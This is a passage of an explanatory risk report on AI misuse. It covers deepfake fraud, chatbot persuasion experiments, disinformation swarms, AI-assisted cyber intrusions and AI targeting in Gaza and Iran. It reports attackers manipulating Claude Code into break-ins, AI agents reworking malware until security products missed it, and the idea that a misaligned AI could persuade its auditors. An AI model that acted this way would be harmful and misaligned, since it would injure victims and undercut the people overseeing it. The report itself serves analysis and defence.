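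AI can make an old type of fraud more convincing. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong received a message about a secret transaction, apparently from the company's chief financial officer in Britain. The employee suspected phishing, but then joined a video call with what appeared to be the chief financial officer and several colleagues. All of them were deepfakes, which are realistic imitations made with AI. The employee made 15 transfers totalling HK$200 million, about US$25 million, and discovered the fraud only after contacting head office. The video call worked because people trust a familiar face, and a phone call to a known number would probably have exposed the fraud. The loss was close to the total that American businesses reported losing to AI-linked email compromise in all of 2025, so a few large cases can greatly change the totals.

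### Supply is not reach

It is easy to show that people are producing disinformation, harder to show how many others see it, and hardest to show that it changes what they believe or how they vote. Much of the public alarm is based only on evidence that people are producing it.

The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks campaign advertising, found more than 220 ads with AI-generated material in the 2026 US election cycle, most of them unlabeled, according to Raw Story's *GOP goes wild on deep fake campaign ads* (2026). Chris Walker's *More Than $137 Million Has Been Spent on AI-Generated Political Ads* (2026) reports that most came from Republican campaigns and showed their Democratic opponents in invented scenes. Solender's *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (2026) describes attack ads with props such as defaced Bibles and a board game with a "Death to America" card. Spending on an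 ad gives some indication of how many people may have seen it, but doesn't show whether it changed their minds.

Foreign governments use AI too. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that it had stopped Iranian operatives who used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and write almost 100 fabricated news stories. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that they aimed to place the stories in small and medium-sized news outlets around the world, and that some legitimate outlets published them. The operatives were trying to reach more people by using the audience and reputation of real news outlets.

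Even a large disinformation campaign can achieve little if few people see it. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes a campaign that Russia's Internet Research Agency ran on Twitter in 2016 with human staff. One per cent of users saw 70 per cent of its content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. The paper adds that the agency also wanted to spread distrust, so the lack of a detected effect on opinions doesn't prove that the campaign failed.

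### How far a chatbot can change a mind

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) reported the largest experiments on AI persuasion in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science*. They asked 76,977 British adults to rate their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100. Most participants then chatted by text with one of 19 AI models, for about nine minutes on average, while the model argued for an assigned position on one of 707 issues. Afterwards they rated the statements again, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of people who had no such conversation.

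On average, the conversations moved people's opinions by about 9 points on the scale of agreement. Conversation was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. A month later, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. The researchers estimated that a system combining the most persuasive features they tested would move people by 16 points, and those who initially disagreed by 26 points.

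Giving the model personal information about the participant added less than half a point on average, which gives little support to the common fear of personalised persuasion. Telling the model to present many facts and pieces of evidence worked best, but it also made the model less accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, fact-checking rated 62 per cent of claims accurate under that instruction, against 78 per cent under others. The false claims seem to be mostly a by-product of producing so many claims, since another model did not become more persuasive when the researchers told it to make things up.

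Chatbots have less effect on people's choice of president than on some other political opinions. In an experiment that Lin and colleagues published in Nature, 2,306 Americans talked with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that the conversations moved support by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, and that about a third of this shift remained after a month. It puts the effect of ordinary political advertising at less than one percentage point of vote choice. In Massachusetts, chatbots moved opinion on a ballot measure about psychedelic drugs by more than 10 points. The effect may have been larger because people had thought less about the issue. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, *Artificial intelligence*, 2025), so a covert operation might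 be more or less persuasive.

A year later, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders. These included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, researched them for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. AI still moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters did, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them narrowed the gap but did not close it. The gap disappeared only when the researchers made the AI write at human speed and length. Normally it wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half.

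The AI was also better than the canvassers at getting people to donate money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who talked to the canvassers gave about 7 pence more than people who had a neutral conversation, and those who talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were inaccurate.

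In a follow-up five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on new donations. This fading matters less to a fraudster, who needs the victim to believe a story only until the payment goes through, than to a campaign that starts months before polling day.

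These results also bear on takeover. Hackenburg and colleagues note that a misaligned AI system could use persuasion on the people who audit it.

### What happened in elections

An effect measured in an experiment can be much smaller in an election, because only some voters will talk to a chatbot. If 5 per cent of voters had a conversation like those in the American experiment, and each moved by 3 points, the average shift across the electorate would be 0.15 points, before counting any effect from the other side's chatbots. That could matter in a very close race, but an operation would have to draw a great many voters into such conversations to make a large difference.

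In *Don't Panic (Yet)*, Simon and Altay (2025) reviewed the evidence on the 2024 elections and concluded that AI did not have the large effects many people had predicted, and that traditional sources of influence mattered more. One reason they give, in the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and elections*, is that mass persuasion is inherently difficult. In one incident, up to 20,000 voters in New Hampshire received calls in which a fake Joe Biden discouraged them from voting. But the Alan Turing Institute found no significant evidence that AI had altered results, according to Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic*.

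This is good evidence against the most alarming forecasts for 2024. It is weaker evidence that AI had no effect, because a small shift is hard to detect among everything else that happens in a campaign. Brookings' *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections* calls the earlier alarm premature, but also describes researchers as "still working in the dark". The tools have also improved since 2024. Ten days before the November 2026 American midterms, Dale Leal's *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign* (2026) said the effect of that year's AI ads was yet to be seen. Election results alone cannot show what effect the ads had, because nobody can observe how the same voters would have behaved without them.

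### The warning about swarms

Schroeder and colleagues worry about malicious AI swarms, which neither past elections nor these experiments have tested. They define a swarm as a group of AI agents that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal while varying what they write, adapt to how people react, work across several platforms and need little human oversight. Older networks of fake accounts were detectable because the accounts behaved too much alike. A swarm could give each account its own slang, interests and posting habits, and one operator could run thousands of accounts.

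A swarm might be effective without winning any arguments. People often judge an opinion by how many others seem to hold it, so thousands of apparently independent accounts could create a false impression of consensus. They could also harass a journalist or politician until that person withdrew from public life. Or they could flood the web with text for future AI models to learn from. A pro-Kremlin network called "Pravda" already appears to be attempting this.

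David Rand and Christopher Summerfield, who jointly supervised the Science study, also co-wrote the swarm paper. Their two positions are consistent because the experiments measured how one conversation affects one person, while the swarm argument is about what people believe everyone else thinks. A small lasting effect in the experiments therefore doesn't refute the swarm argument.

In October 2026, Schroeder and Badji acknowledged in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* that there was no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms running influence operations at scale, although the components were becoming better and easier to obtain. The capability they warn about is plausible, but nobody has measured its effect on real communities. The sceptics' best evidence comes from elections held before that capability was available.

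Publicising fakes, the usual remedy, may itself do harm. Josephine Walker (2026) reports in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* that experts worry voters will start to doubt real footage as well. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that some operators might even welcome being caught, because exposure would spread confusion.

### What holds the harm back

The main protection against mass persuasion is that most people have limited attention for it. Participants in the 2026 experiments had signed up for a paid study, and their conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. Outside a study, a political chatbot competes for attention with friends, work, entertainment and rival campaigns. Limited attention protects people less when they start the conversation themselves, as many do when they ask a general-purpose chatbot about politics. The company that trains the chatbot then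 has influence over them, and this influence doesn't depend on an outsider breaking into the system.

Banks can stop a fraud even after the victim believes it. In 2025 an FBI team asked banks to freeze payments in 3,900 cases and saved $679 million (58 per cent) of the $1.16 billion at stake. But that $1.16 billion equalled less than 6 per cent of all losses reported that year. Banks also have little power over cryptocurrency payments, which usually cannot be reversed. Cryptocurrency featured in 54 per cent of all reported losses and 74 per cent of AI-linked ones, so this protection is weaker against AI-linked fraud than against fraud overall.

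Social media platforms can look for suspicious coordination without judging whether each post is true. But their incentives are mixed, because fake accounts increase the activity figures on which advertising revenue depends, although platforms would also lose money if there were so many fakes that users left. Detection is also becoming harder. Ahmed reports that in tests by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, most chatbots could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had generated the material themselves. Labels may help less than people hope, since Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling a message as AI-generated did not make it less persuasive.

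Courts can punish the people responsible for fraud and disinformation if the police can find and reach them. American and Indian authorities have made more than 475 arrests over fraudulent call centres since 2022. Other gangs operate from places where international police cooperation is harder, and intelligence services face little risk of punishment by another country's courts. In domestic politics there may be no offence to prosecute, because the United States has no federal rules on AI in political advertising. The politicians who would write such rules may also benefit from the ads.

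### The five questions

Criminals, campaigns and governments use AI for fraud and disinformation for ordinary reasons, and most of them would stop if it no longer benefited them. Swarms of AI agents are a slight complication, because Schroeder and colleagues think they might drift away from their operators' instructions, and misuse would then start to turn into misalignment.

AI lets fraudsters and propagandists converse with people at little expense and imitate faces and voices that people have learned to trust. It is uncertain how much harm this adds in fraud, because the official figures show only that a complaint mentioned AI. The added harm to elections is even more uncertain.

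Fraud losses grow roughly in proportion to the number of victims. A gang that defrauds a thousand people has not weakened the banks or the police, whereas an AI system that gained power could use it to gain more. Disinformation is harder to classify because it could damage the courts, election authorities and news organisations that correct it, and so contribute to a wider collapse.

Many frauds are discovered soon enough to help protect other people. In March 2025 a house buyer in Missouri wired over $1.3 million to a criminal's account, and the FBI had it frozen. When a city government in Oregon sent more than $6 million to the same account the next month, the bank recognised the account and raised the alarm in time for the payment to be recalled. The FBI does not mention AI in either case. But of the 3,780 people the agency warned about cryptocurrency investment scams in 2025, 78 per cent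 did not know they were being cheated. Disinformation is even less visible, because people whose minds it changes do not file complaints.

Frontier developers can do less to prevent fraud and disinformation than to prevent a takeover. They can close accounts, as OpenAI did with the Iranian operatives, but a determined user can switch to an open model, which anyone can download and modify. In the Science study, extra training made a small open model (8 billion parameters) at least as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, concludes that it is impractical to stop sophisticated users from misusing models, and recommends managing the consequences instead. Much of that work falls to banks, platforms and the police, to lawmakers who write rules on deepfakes and manipulation, and to publishers who can prove where their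 genuine material came from.

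## Cyberattacks by people using AI

Fraud and disinformation work only if somebody believes them, but hackers can often get in through a flaw in a program even if everyone who uses it behaves sensibly. AI now helps hackers at nearly every step of a break-in. In the attacks described here, people chose the targets and stood to gain from the result, which distinguishes them from attacks that no human ordered.

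### The stages of an intrusion

Attackers first find out which computers and programs a victim uses. They then get in through a flaw in the software, a stolen password or a message that tricks an employee. Once inside, they look for more passwords and move towards the machines that hold something valuable. They copy what they want, often leave themselves a way back in, and use the copied data to make money, gather intelligence or apply political pressure.

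Much of this work used to be slow because intruders had to make sense of a different network at every organisation. AI agents can do that quickly and write the small programs they need along the way. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) treats this help throughout an intrusion as a greater danger than AI's ability to write exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw). The report covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and the examples below come from it.

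| Stage | What attackers used AI for |
|---|---|
| Choosing a way in | Mapping the email and remote-access systems of possible victims |
| Getting in | Setting up phishing sites, sending the emails and watching for successes |
| Moving around | Running commands on victims' systems, collecting passwords and spreading through their networks |
| Copying data | Extracting and sorting hundreds of gigabytes of stolen files |
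| Staying hidden | Rebuilding malicious software whenever a security product detected it |

All five examples come from one espionage group, which Anthropic links to the Russian state. In the last example, the group's AI agents checked whether security products could detect its hacking tools, and kept modifying the tools until the products could not. Attackers used to have to spend time and money on a new tool once a security company learned to recognise the old one. At least in theory, a capable attacker could now use AI agents to get around new detections faster than defenders can produce them.

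The people in these operations mainly set the targets and reviewed the results. Some gave their agents a general goal, such as retrieving data from a list of companies, and did not understand the networks the agents were searching.

### From thirty targets to 400 million records

An early case shows the same division of labour. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a spying operation that the company detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers first chose valuable targets by hand, according to Campus Technology's *Cyber Espionage Campaign Exploits Claude Code Tool to Infiltrate Global Targets* (2025). They then manipulated Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into attempting break-ins at about 30 organisations. Only a few attempts succeeded.

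The attack on Mexican government agencies began about three months later and did far more damage. The Israeli company Gambit Security uncovered it. According to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic's Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026), someone writing in Spanish told Claude to act as an elite hacker, find flaws in government networks, write programs to exploit them and work out how to automate the data theft. Claude identified 20 flaws, according to SC Media's *Mexico reportedly breached via Claude exploitation*. The victims included the federal tax authority, the civil registry and Monterrey's water utility.

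Published accounts differ on how many attackers there were and how many records they stole. Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* attributes the attack to a small group, while other accounts mention a single attacker. Early reports put the theft at about 195 million taxpayer records, plus other files. Lee gives a later figure of about 400 million, which also covers vehicle, patient and electoral records. Mexico has only about 130 million people, so neither figure is a count of victims. Many people must appear several times, and some records may belong to companies or dead people.

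The group that Anthropic calls GTG-10007, which targeted roughly 50 organisations, was probably based in the Chinese city of Changsha. Two of its members were undergraduates, and one of them was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking at a security company. The group ran what it called "agent swarms", in which a lead agent divided the work among many others running in parallel. The system saved target lists, stolen passwords and instructions between sessions, and some of its agents kept working while the operators were away.

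In one project, the group took apart the software of network devices to look for zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the software's maker. Agents suggested where flaws might be, wrote exploits and tested them on copies in a laboratory, producing more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. The group also stole student data from an education company, entered a retailer's live systems and retrieved citizens' names, phone numbers and addresses from a government agency in Southeast Asia. It targeted 50 organisations but did not break into all of them, and its members focused their own hands-on work on victims in China.

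Suspected affiliates of the extortion gang ShinyHunters broke into a software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. They also copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, which can let an intruder into an account without a password, from over 40 companies in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all the work. In another case, attackers went from one stolen token to full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours. A security team that reviews its alerts each morning could miss the whole attack.

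These cases show what attackers can do with AI, but not how common such attacks are. Anthropic chose them because they were notable, and it can observe only people who use its own models. It is also hard to say how much of the damage AI caused. Anthropic compares the speed, scale and depth of each operation with what it thinks the attackers could have managed without AI, and judges that similar campaigns would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. That seems plausible for the students and for a lone activist who attacked European political parties, but it is less clear for Russian intelligence, which already had skilled hackers.

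### The same ability finds flaws and repairs them

Programmers and attackers both have to find a software flaw before they can fix or exploit it. So when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it withheld the model from general release and started Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access so they could secure their software. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* reports that the model had found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and web browser. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* urges policymakers to treat such abilities as a national security risk, and notes that models had already shown sophisticated hacking skills throughout 2025.

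Some commentators thought Anthropic was exaggerating Mythos' cyber capabilities. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a June review of the public evidence, makes the dispute easier to settle by separating the skill of discovering a flaw from the skill of developing an exploit for it. An attacker needs both, but a defender can often repair a flaw without writing a working exploit.

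The evidence for a jump in exploit development is strong. Epoch AI combined about 15 tests into one index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. Some sceptics of this jump had compared OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview, or had used tests so easy that both models scored near the maximum.

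It is harder to say whether the model was much better at discovering flaws. Across 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws on record rose to about 2.4 times its 2025 level in April and 3.6 times in May. But Glasswing came with up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and an equally large search with older models might have found many of the same flaws. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already checked their code with several AI tools. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in the code and raised four false alarms. Its main advantage may be that it can test a suspected flaw by trying to exploit it, so people waste less time on false alarms.

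The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* found a significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. These results don't show how the model would do against an alert opponent, and the journalist Tom Quinn reports that the institute could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

### Who benefits more

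Defenders have some advantages. They can search their own code before anyone else sees it, and one repair can protect every customer who installs it. In August 2026, OpenAI offered GPT-5.6-Cyber to approved security professionals. According to Lee, the model found previously unknown flaws in the engine behind Google's Chrome browser, and Google fixed them.

But finding a flaw protects nobody until users install the repair, and publishing the repair also helps attackers, who can compare the old code with the new. Suppose attackers need 20 days to turn a published repair into a working exploit, and a company takes 30 days to install it. The company is exposed for 10 days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, the company is exposed for 29 days, though its software has no more flaws than before. Installing repairs within two days would cut the exposure to one day. This is why Epoch AI concludes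 that wide access to models like Mythos would require much faster patching.

The benefits of AI-assisted software repair will reach well-run technology companies long before they reach many of the organisations that people depend on in an emergency. A phone or browser can update itself overnight, but a hospital scanner or a pumping station may need testing first, and a small business may not know that it runs the affected software.

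Even if Glasswing removed every flaw from a company's software, an intruder could still get in with a valid password or key. Most of the ShinyHunters break-ins began with stolen or carelessly exposed credentials, and one operator downloaded 1.8 million Android apps to search them for passwords and keys that developers had left inside.

Rescorla is probably right that attackers have the advantage for now and may keep it for some time. This need not be permanent, because AI can, at least in principle, find flaws in old code faster than programmers introduce new ones, and some organisations will install fixes automatically. The transition is the dangerous period, because attackers can adopt a new model in an afternoon, faster than a water company can replace its control systems.

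### The PHP emergency

The contest was tested publicly in October 2026. With the help of AI, researchers had found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs about 70 per cent of websites. The flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in. The PHP team planned to release fixes on 21 October, but word got out early. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) collects reports from the following weeks, including one from Amazon, whose decoy servers recorded an attempted attack on 17 October, four days before the flaws became public.

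Many websites went offline as a precaution. Large hosting companies moved quickly, and *Your WordPress.com Site Is Protected Against PHP2Shell Vulnerabilities* (Stewart, 2026) told customers on the day of the release that they needed to do nothing. By 26 October a laboratory in Delft had counted more than 50,000 attempts from 70 countries, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. A researcher had also recorded 35 successful break-ins on decoy servers he had set up to be easy to attack. But nobody had reported mass exploitation, and one security company withdrew its earlier statement linking the flaws to an attack on a European government agency.

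A few skilled attackers did better. Greig (2026) reports in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* that one monitoring company had seen at least six successful exploitations by 29 October. Dream's *Chained PHP2Shell Exploit Roots 25 Servers, including US Government Servers* (2026) describes an apparently Chinese campaign that took full control of 25 servers in the United States, Japan, Taiwan and South Korea. The attackers then focused on three servers in an environment linked to the US government. Dream, which sells security products, found Claude Code and an AI hacking platform on the attackers' machines, but this doesn't show how much of the work AI did.

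In December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted. Fast patching probably helped, but luck may have too. According to one explanation Tsai quotes, the attack depended on reaching the same "slot" on a server twice, which is easy on a quiet test machine and difficult on a busy website. But the security company Trail of Bits said within days that it had a private exploit that worked on ordinary servers under load. If it did, the flaws were as dangerous as people feared, and too few attackers had worked out how to use them before the patches spread. *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (Arghire, 2026) reported a related flaw on 23 November.

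### How bad a cyberattack could be

So far, most of the harm in these cases has been data theft, which was the reported damage even at Monterrey's water utility. The worst attacks would stop services that people need to stay alive. The ShinyHunters affiliates, whose victims included an energy company, claimed they could remotely control the current in electric car chargers at customers' homes. Someone who could switch thousands of chargers on and off together might be able to disturb a local power grid.

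Attackers stopped essential services well before they had AI, and the recoveries give some idea of how long the damage lasts:

- **Power.** In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Engineers drove to the substations, worked the switches by hand and restored supply within hours.
- **Hospitals.** In May 2017 malicious software called WannaCry locked computers around the world, and hospitals in England cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. Most were working normally again within about a week.
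- **Shipping and trade.** A month later NotPetya, an attack aimed at Ukraine, spread worldwide and did damage that the US government put at $10 billion. The shipping company Maersk reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in ten days.
- **Payments.** In February 2024 an attack on Change Healthcare, which handles medical payments in the United States, left many doctors and pharmacies unable to bill insurers normally for weeks.

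Each attack disabled computers but left most of the physical equipment, and the people who knew how to run it, unharmed. Recovery still depended on preparation and sometimes on luck. Maersk could rebuild its network partly because a power cut in Ghana had disconnected one machine that held a clean copy of essential data. Ukraine's engineers could fall back on manual switches, which a more automated grid might no longer have. An attacker who planned ahead could make recovery harder. The activist in Anthropic's report corrupted one victim's backups so that restoring them would bring back the infection.

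Fox's *5 Takes on Mythos* describes a range of opinion about such models, from the view that they could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage to the view that they are overhyped. Damage on that scale would cost at least 20 times as much as NotPetya and more than Hurricane Katrina. Nobody has published a convincing way to estimate how likely it is. A weeks-long blackout across a large region could also kill many people, because water pumps, pharmacies and food supplies all need electricity.

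Extinction is a much less likely result, and analysts rarely treat a cyberattack by people as a possible cause on its own. A cyberattack cannot reach the remote populations that sceptical forecasters pointed to, and survivors elsewhere would still have tools, crops and the knowledge to repair things. The attack would also have to work against a huge variety of equipment at once, and even the PHP exploits behaved differently from one server to the next. Most attackers do not want to cause that much damage. A thief needs working banks, and a government that attacked the world's power grids would risk losing its own. These reasons are weaker when a cyberattack is part of a war or another disaster.

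### The five questions

Governments, criminals and activists carry out these attacks, and each has something to lose. A government risks retaliation, and a student caught hacking would lose a career in security. But these risks deter attackers only if investigators can identify them. A sophisticated attack used to suggest a well-funded state. Anthropic says sophistication is no longer a reliable clue, because individuals can now run operations that once needed a team.

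AI adds speed and reach to cyberattacks, most obviously for attackers with little skill or money. Some of them use it without paying. The activist ran a month-long campaign on stolen API keys, which are codes that give a program access to an AI service, so the keys' owners got the bill and came under suspicion.

The harm is limited because attackers still need a way in and victims' systems differ. These limits hinder a mass attack more than a patient attempt on one valuable target. When prevention fails, separate copies of important data and the ability to run equipment by hand shorten the disruption.

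Extortion works only if the victim knows about it, so many attacks eventually become known. Spies try to stay hidden, and some of their intrusions may never be discovered. Once someone finds a flaw, programmers can fix it for everyone, which is rarely possible with disinformation. A fix helps the people whose records were stolen in Mexico less, because it can't undo the theft of their tax details.

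Prevention depends on thousands of organisations as well as on frontier developers. Software makers have to fix flaws, and everyone else has to install the fixes and protect their passwords and keys. Developers can close accounts and give defenders a head start with new models. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with Mythos or its other most capable models in the period it covered, although attackers accomplished a lot with weaker ones. Defenders also lose their head start if attackers get access to the new model. One Russian-speaking criminal attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, trying to reach a version of Claude that Anthropic had not yet released. The criminal never reached it but did steal other companies' keys.

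## Military targeting and autonomous weapons

Fraud and hacking are crimes almost everywhere, but a soldier who kills an enemy fighter in a war usually commits no crime. An army that uses AI to find or attack targets acts under a state's authority, and the system's purpose is often to kill. Judging whether an AI-assisted strike went wrong therefore requires more than the number of deaths. It also requires knowing who died, what error, if any, led to their deaths, and who is responsible.

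Armies use AI for targeting in two main ways. A decision-support system proposes targets or actions, and a human formally decides. An autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Most of the well-documented deaths involve decision support, although headlines about "killer robots" focus on autonomous weapons.

### What the law of war requires

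The law of war, also known as international humanitarian law, permits killing but limits whom an army may attack and how much harm it may cause to civilians. Under the principle of distinction, armed forces may attack fighters and military objects such as bases and weapons stores, but not civilians, except those taking a direct part in the fighting. Under the principle of proportionality, they may not attack even a lawful target if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Commanders must also take feasible precautions, including checking that a target is military.

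Software can help assess whether an attack is proportionate, for instance by estimating how many people are in a building. But it can't determine how many civilian deaths a given military advantage would justify, because there is no agreed formula for weighing the two.

The law judges commanders on the information they had before the strike, so a commander who makes an honest and reasonable mistake can kill many civilians without committing a war crime. AI makes it harder to hold anyone accountable because several people may share the mistake. The analyst may have believed the software, the commander may have believed the analyst, and the programmers may not have known how the army would use their work. If none of them meant to attack civilians, a court may be unable to convict anyone. The state remains responsible for what its forces do, but victims seldom have access to a court that can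 make it pay compensation.

### From sensor to strike

Military planners divide an attack into steps known as a kill chain. One version, given in Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), is "find, fix, track, target, engage, assess". Decision-support software is used mostly before anyone fires, and an error in an early step can carry through all the later ones.

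Targeting starts with data from satellites, drones, radars and phones, far more than analysts can look at. Ukraine's deputy defence minister said in 2025 that AI analysed more than 50,000 video streams from the front each month, according to Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026). Some of the data will be out of date or belong to the wrong person. Common Dreams quotes an Israeli officer on what happened when a suspect had given his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger: "that person will be bombed in his house with his family".

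Software then combines the records and looks for patterns. In *Expedient or Reckless?*, the war crimes researcher Christopher Elliott (2024) describes a common method. People decide which attributes enemy fighters have, and the software finds everyone who has those attributes. If the attributes are being male, of fighting age and connected to someone in the enemy's political or administrative apparatus, the software will find many people who have never fought.

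If the result is a score, somebody has to decide how high a score makes a person a possible target. A lower threshold produces more targets and more mistakes. Some systems also rank the targets and propose aircraft and munitions for each one.

A human then approves or rejects the software's proposal, and can catch earlier errors if they have time to look at the underlying evidence. A hurried reviewer is more likely to accept the proposal. This tendency is called automation bias, which GZERO Media describes as trusting a fast, confident system more than a slow, sceptical human.

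After a strike, the army should find out whom it hit. If it records the dead as enemies without checking, nobody learns of any mistakes and the targeting system still looks accurate.

### Small error rates and long lists

In an invented example, an army scores one million men in a territory by how closely they resemble known fighters. Of these men, 20,000 are fighters. The army can choose one of three score thresholds for its target list.

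| | Strict threshold | Medium threshold | Loose threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters on the list | 12,000 (60% of fighters) | 18,000 (90%) | 19,000 (95%) |
| Civilians on the list | 980 (0.1% of civilians) | 9,800 (1%) | 29,400 (3%) |
| Length of the list | 12,980 | 27,800 | 48,400 |
| Share of the list who are civilians | 8% | 35% | 61% |

At the medium threshold, the system wrongly lists only one civilian in a hundred, but more than a third of the people on the list are civilians because the territory has 49 civilian men for every fighter. An army short of targets may still be tempted to use the loose threshold, which adds 1,000 fighters and 19,600 civilians. Human review will not remove any civilians from the list if the reviewer only checks that each target is a man.

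A claim of "90 per cent accuracy" also needs explaining. It might mean that 10 per cent of the people on the list don't belong there. But if it means that the system misclassifies 10 per cent of all the men, the list in this example would contain 98,000 civilians and 18,000 fighters.

### Lavender in Gaza

The best-known case is the Israeli system that the journalist Yuval Abraham described in *‘Lavender’* (April 2024). Six Israeli intelligence officers said that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war in Gaza, which began in October 2023. They said it made errors in about 10 per cent of cases, and one said he usually spent about "20 seconds" on a target, just long enough to make sure the target was a man. The army often attacked these men at home at night, when their families were there.

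According to Fortune (2024), Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, and the data used to develop it included some civil defence workers. The officers were all anonymous, and Fortune could not verify their claims.

If 10 per cent of the 37,000 were errors, the system wrongly marked 3,700 people. The number of wrongful deaths can't be worked out from this figure, because nobody has published how many people on the list the army attacked, and the figure leaves out relatives who died with them. The error rate may also have been higher in practice. Ynetnews reports that the 10 per cent figure came from checking a random sample before the army approved extensive use. Officers also described constant pressure to supply more targets, and Elliott notes their claim that the army's cyber-intelligence unit widened the search criteria in the first weeks of the war. An accuracy check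 under narrower criteria would not apply to the longer list.

The Israeli army disputes much of this. In a statement in The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it calls Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and denies using AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It says analysts must independently check each target, officers assess the expected civilian harm from each strike, and it does not carry out strikes where that harm would be excessive.

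The army and the officers agree that the software gathered information on suspected militants and that a human approved each attack, but they disagree about how much the human did. Elliott suggests that the army is describing how its process should work, while the officers are describing how people actually used the software. He notes that the army did not explicitly deny the 20-second figure.

The air force said it had struck 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour. Elliott guesses that ten lawyers were on duty at a time, in which case each target would have got about 17 minutes of one lawyer's attention. Cox, a former military lawyer, replied in the comments that the law does not require a lawyer to review every target, and that doing so is often impossible in a large war. He also thought Elliott trusted anonymous sources too readily.

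Cox is right that missing legal reviews don't prove that a strike was unlawful, but somebody still has to check each target, and a list of 37,000 makes this very difficult. One officer spending 20 seconds on each name would need about 206 hours. If 100 officers split the list and spent an hour on each name, they would need more than six weeks of eight-hour days. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the Israeli army used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations, and warned that the tools could lead soldiers to break the rule of distinction. According to RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, the army used AI more for speed than for accuracy, though outsiders cannot fully verify the claims without access to the systems.

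### Maven and the school in Minab

The United States has used AI for targeting on a larger scale. The Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir, combines data from many sources to identify targets and helps choose weapons for them. More than 100,000 military and civilian personnel use it (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Maven could process fewer than 100 targets a day before it included large language models and 5,000 afterwards, according to Washington Post figures cited by Rudaw. One of those models was Claude, which ranked targets by importance and drafted a legal justification for each strike, according to Air Force Times.

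The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. They struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to O'Connor (2026) in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Harding (2026) reports in *AI at war in Iran* that Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the region, said AI did in seconds work that used to take hours or days, but that a human always made the final decision.

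It is less clear how much the strikes depended on Maven. In March, Chatham House said its exact role was unknown. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy in Focus, says Maven supported almost all of 13,500 strikes. But "supported" could mean that it proposed the target, or only that officers used it to look at a map.

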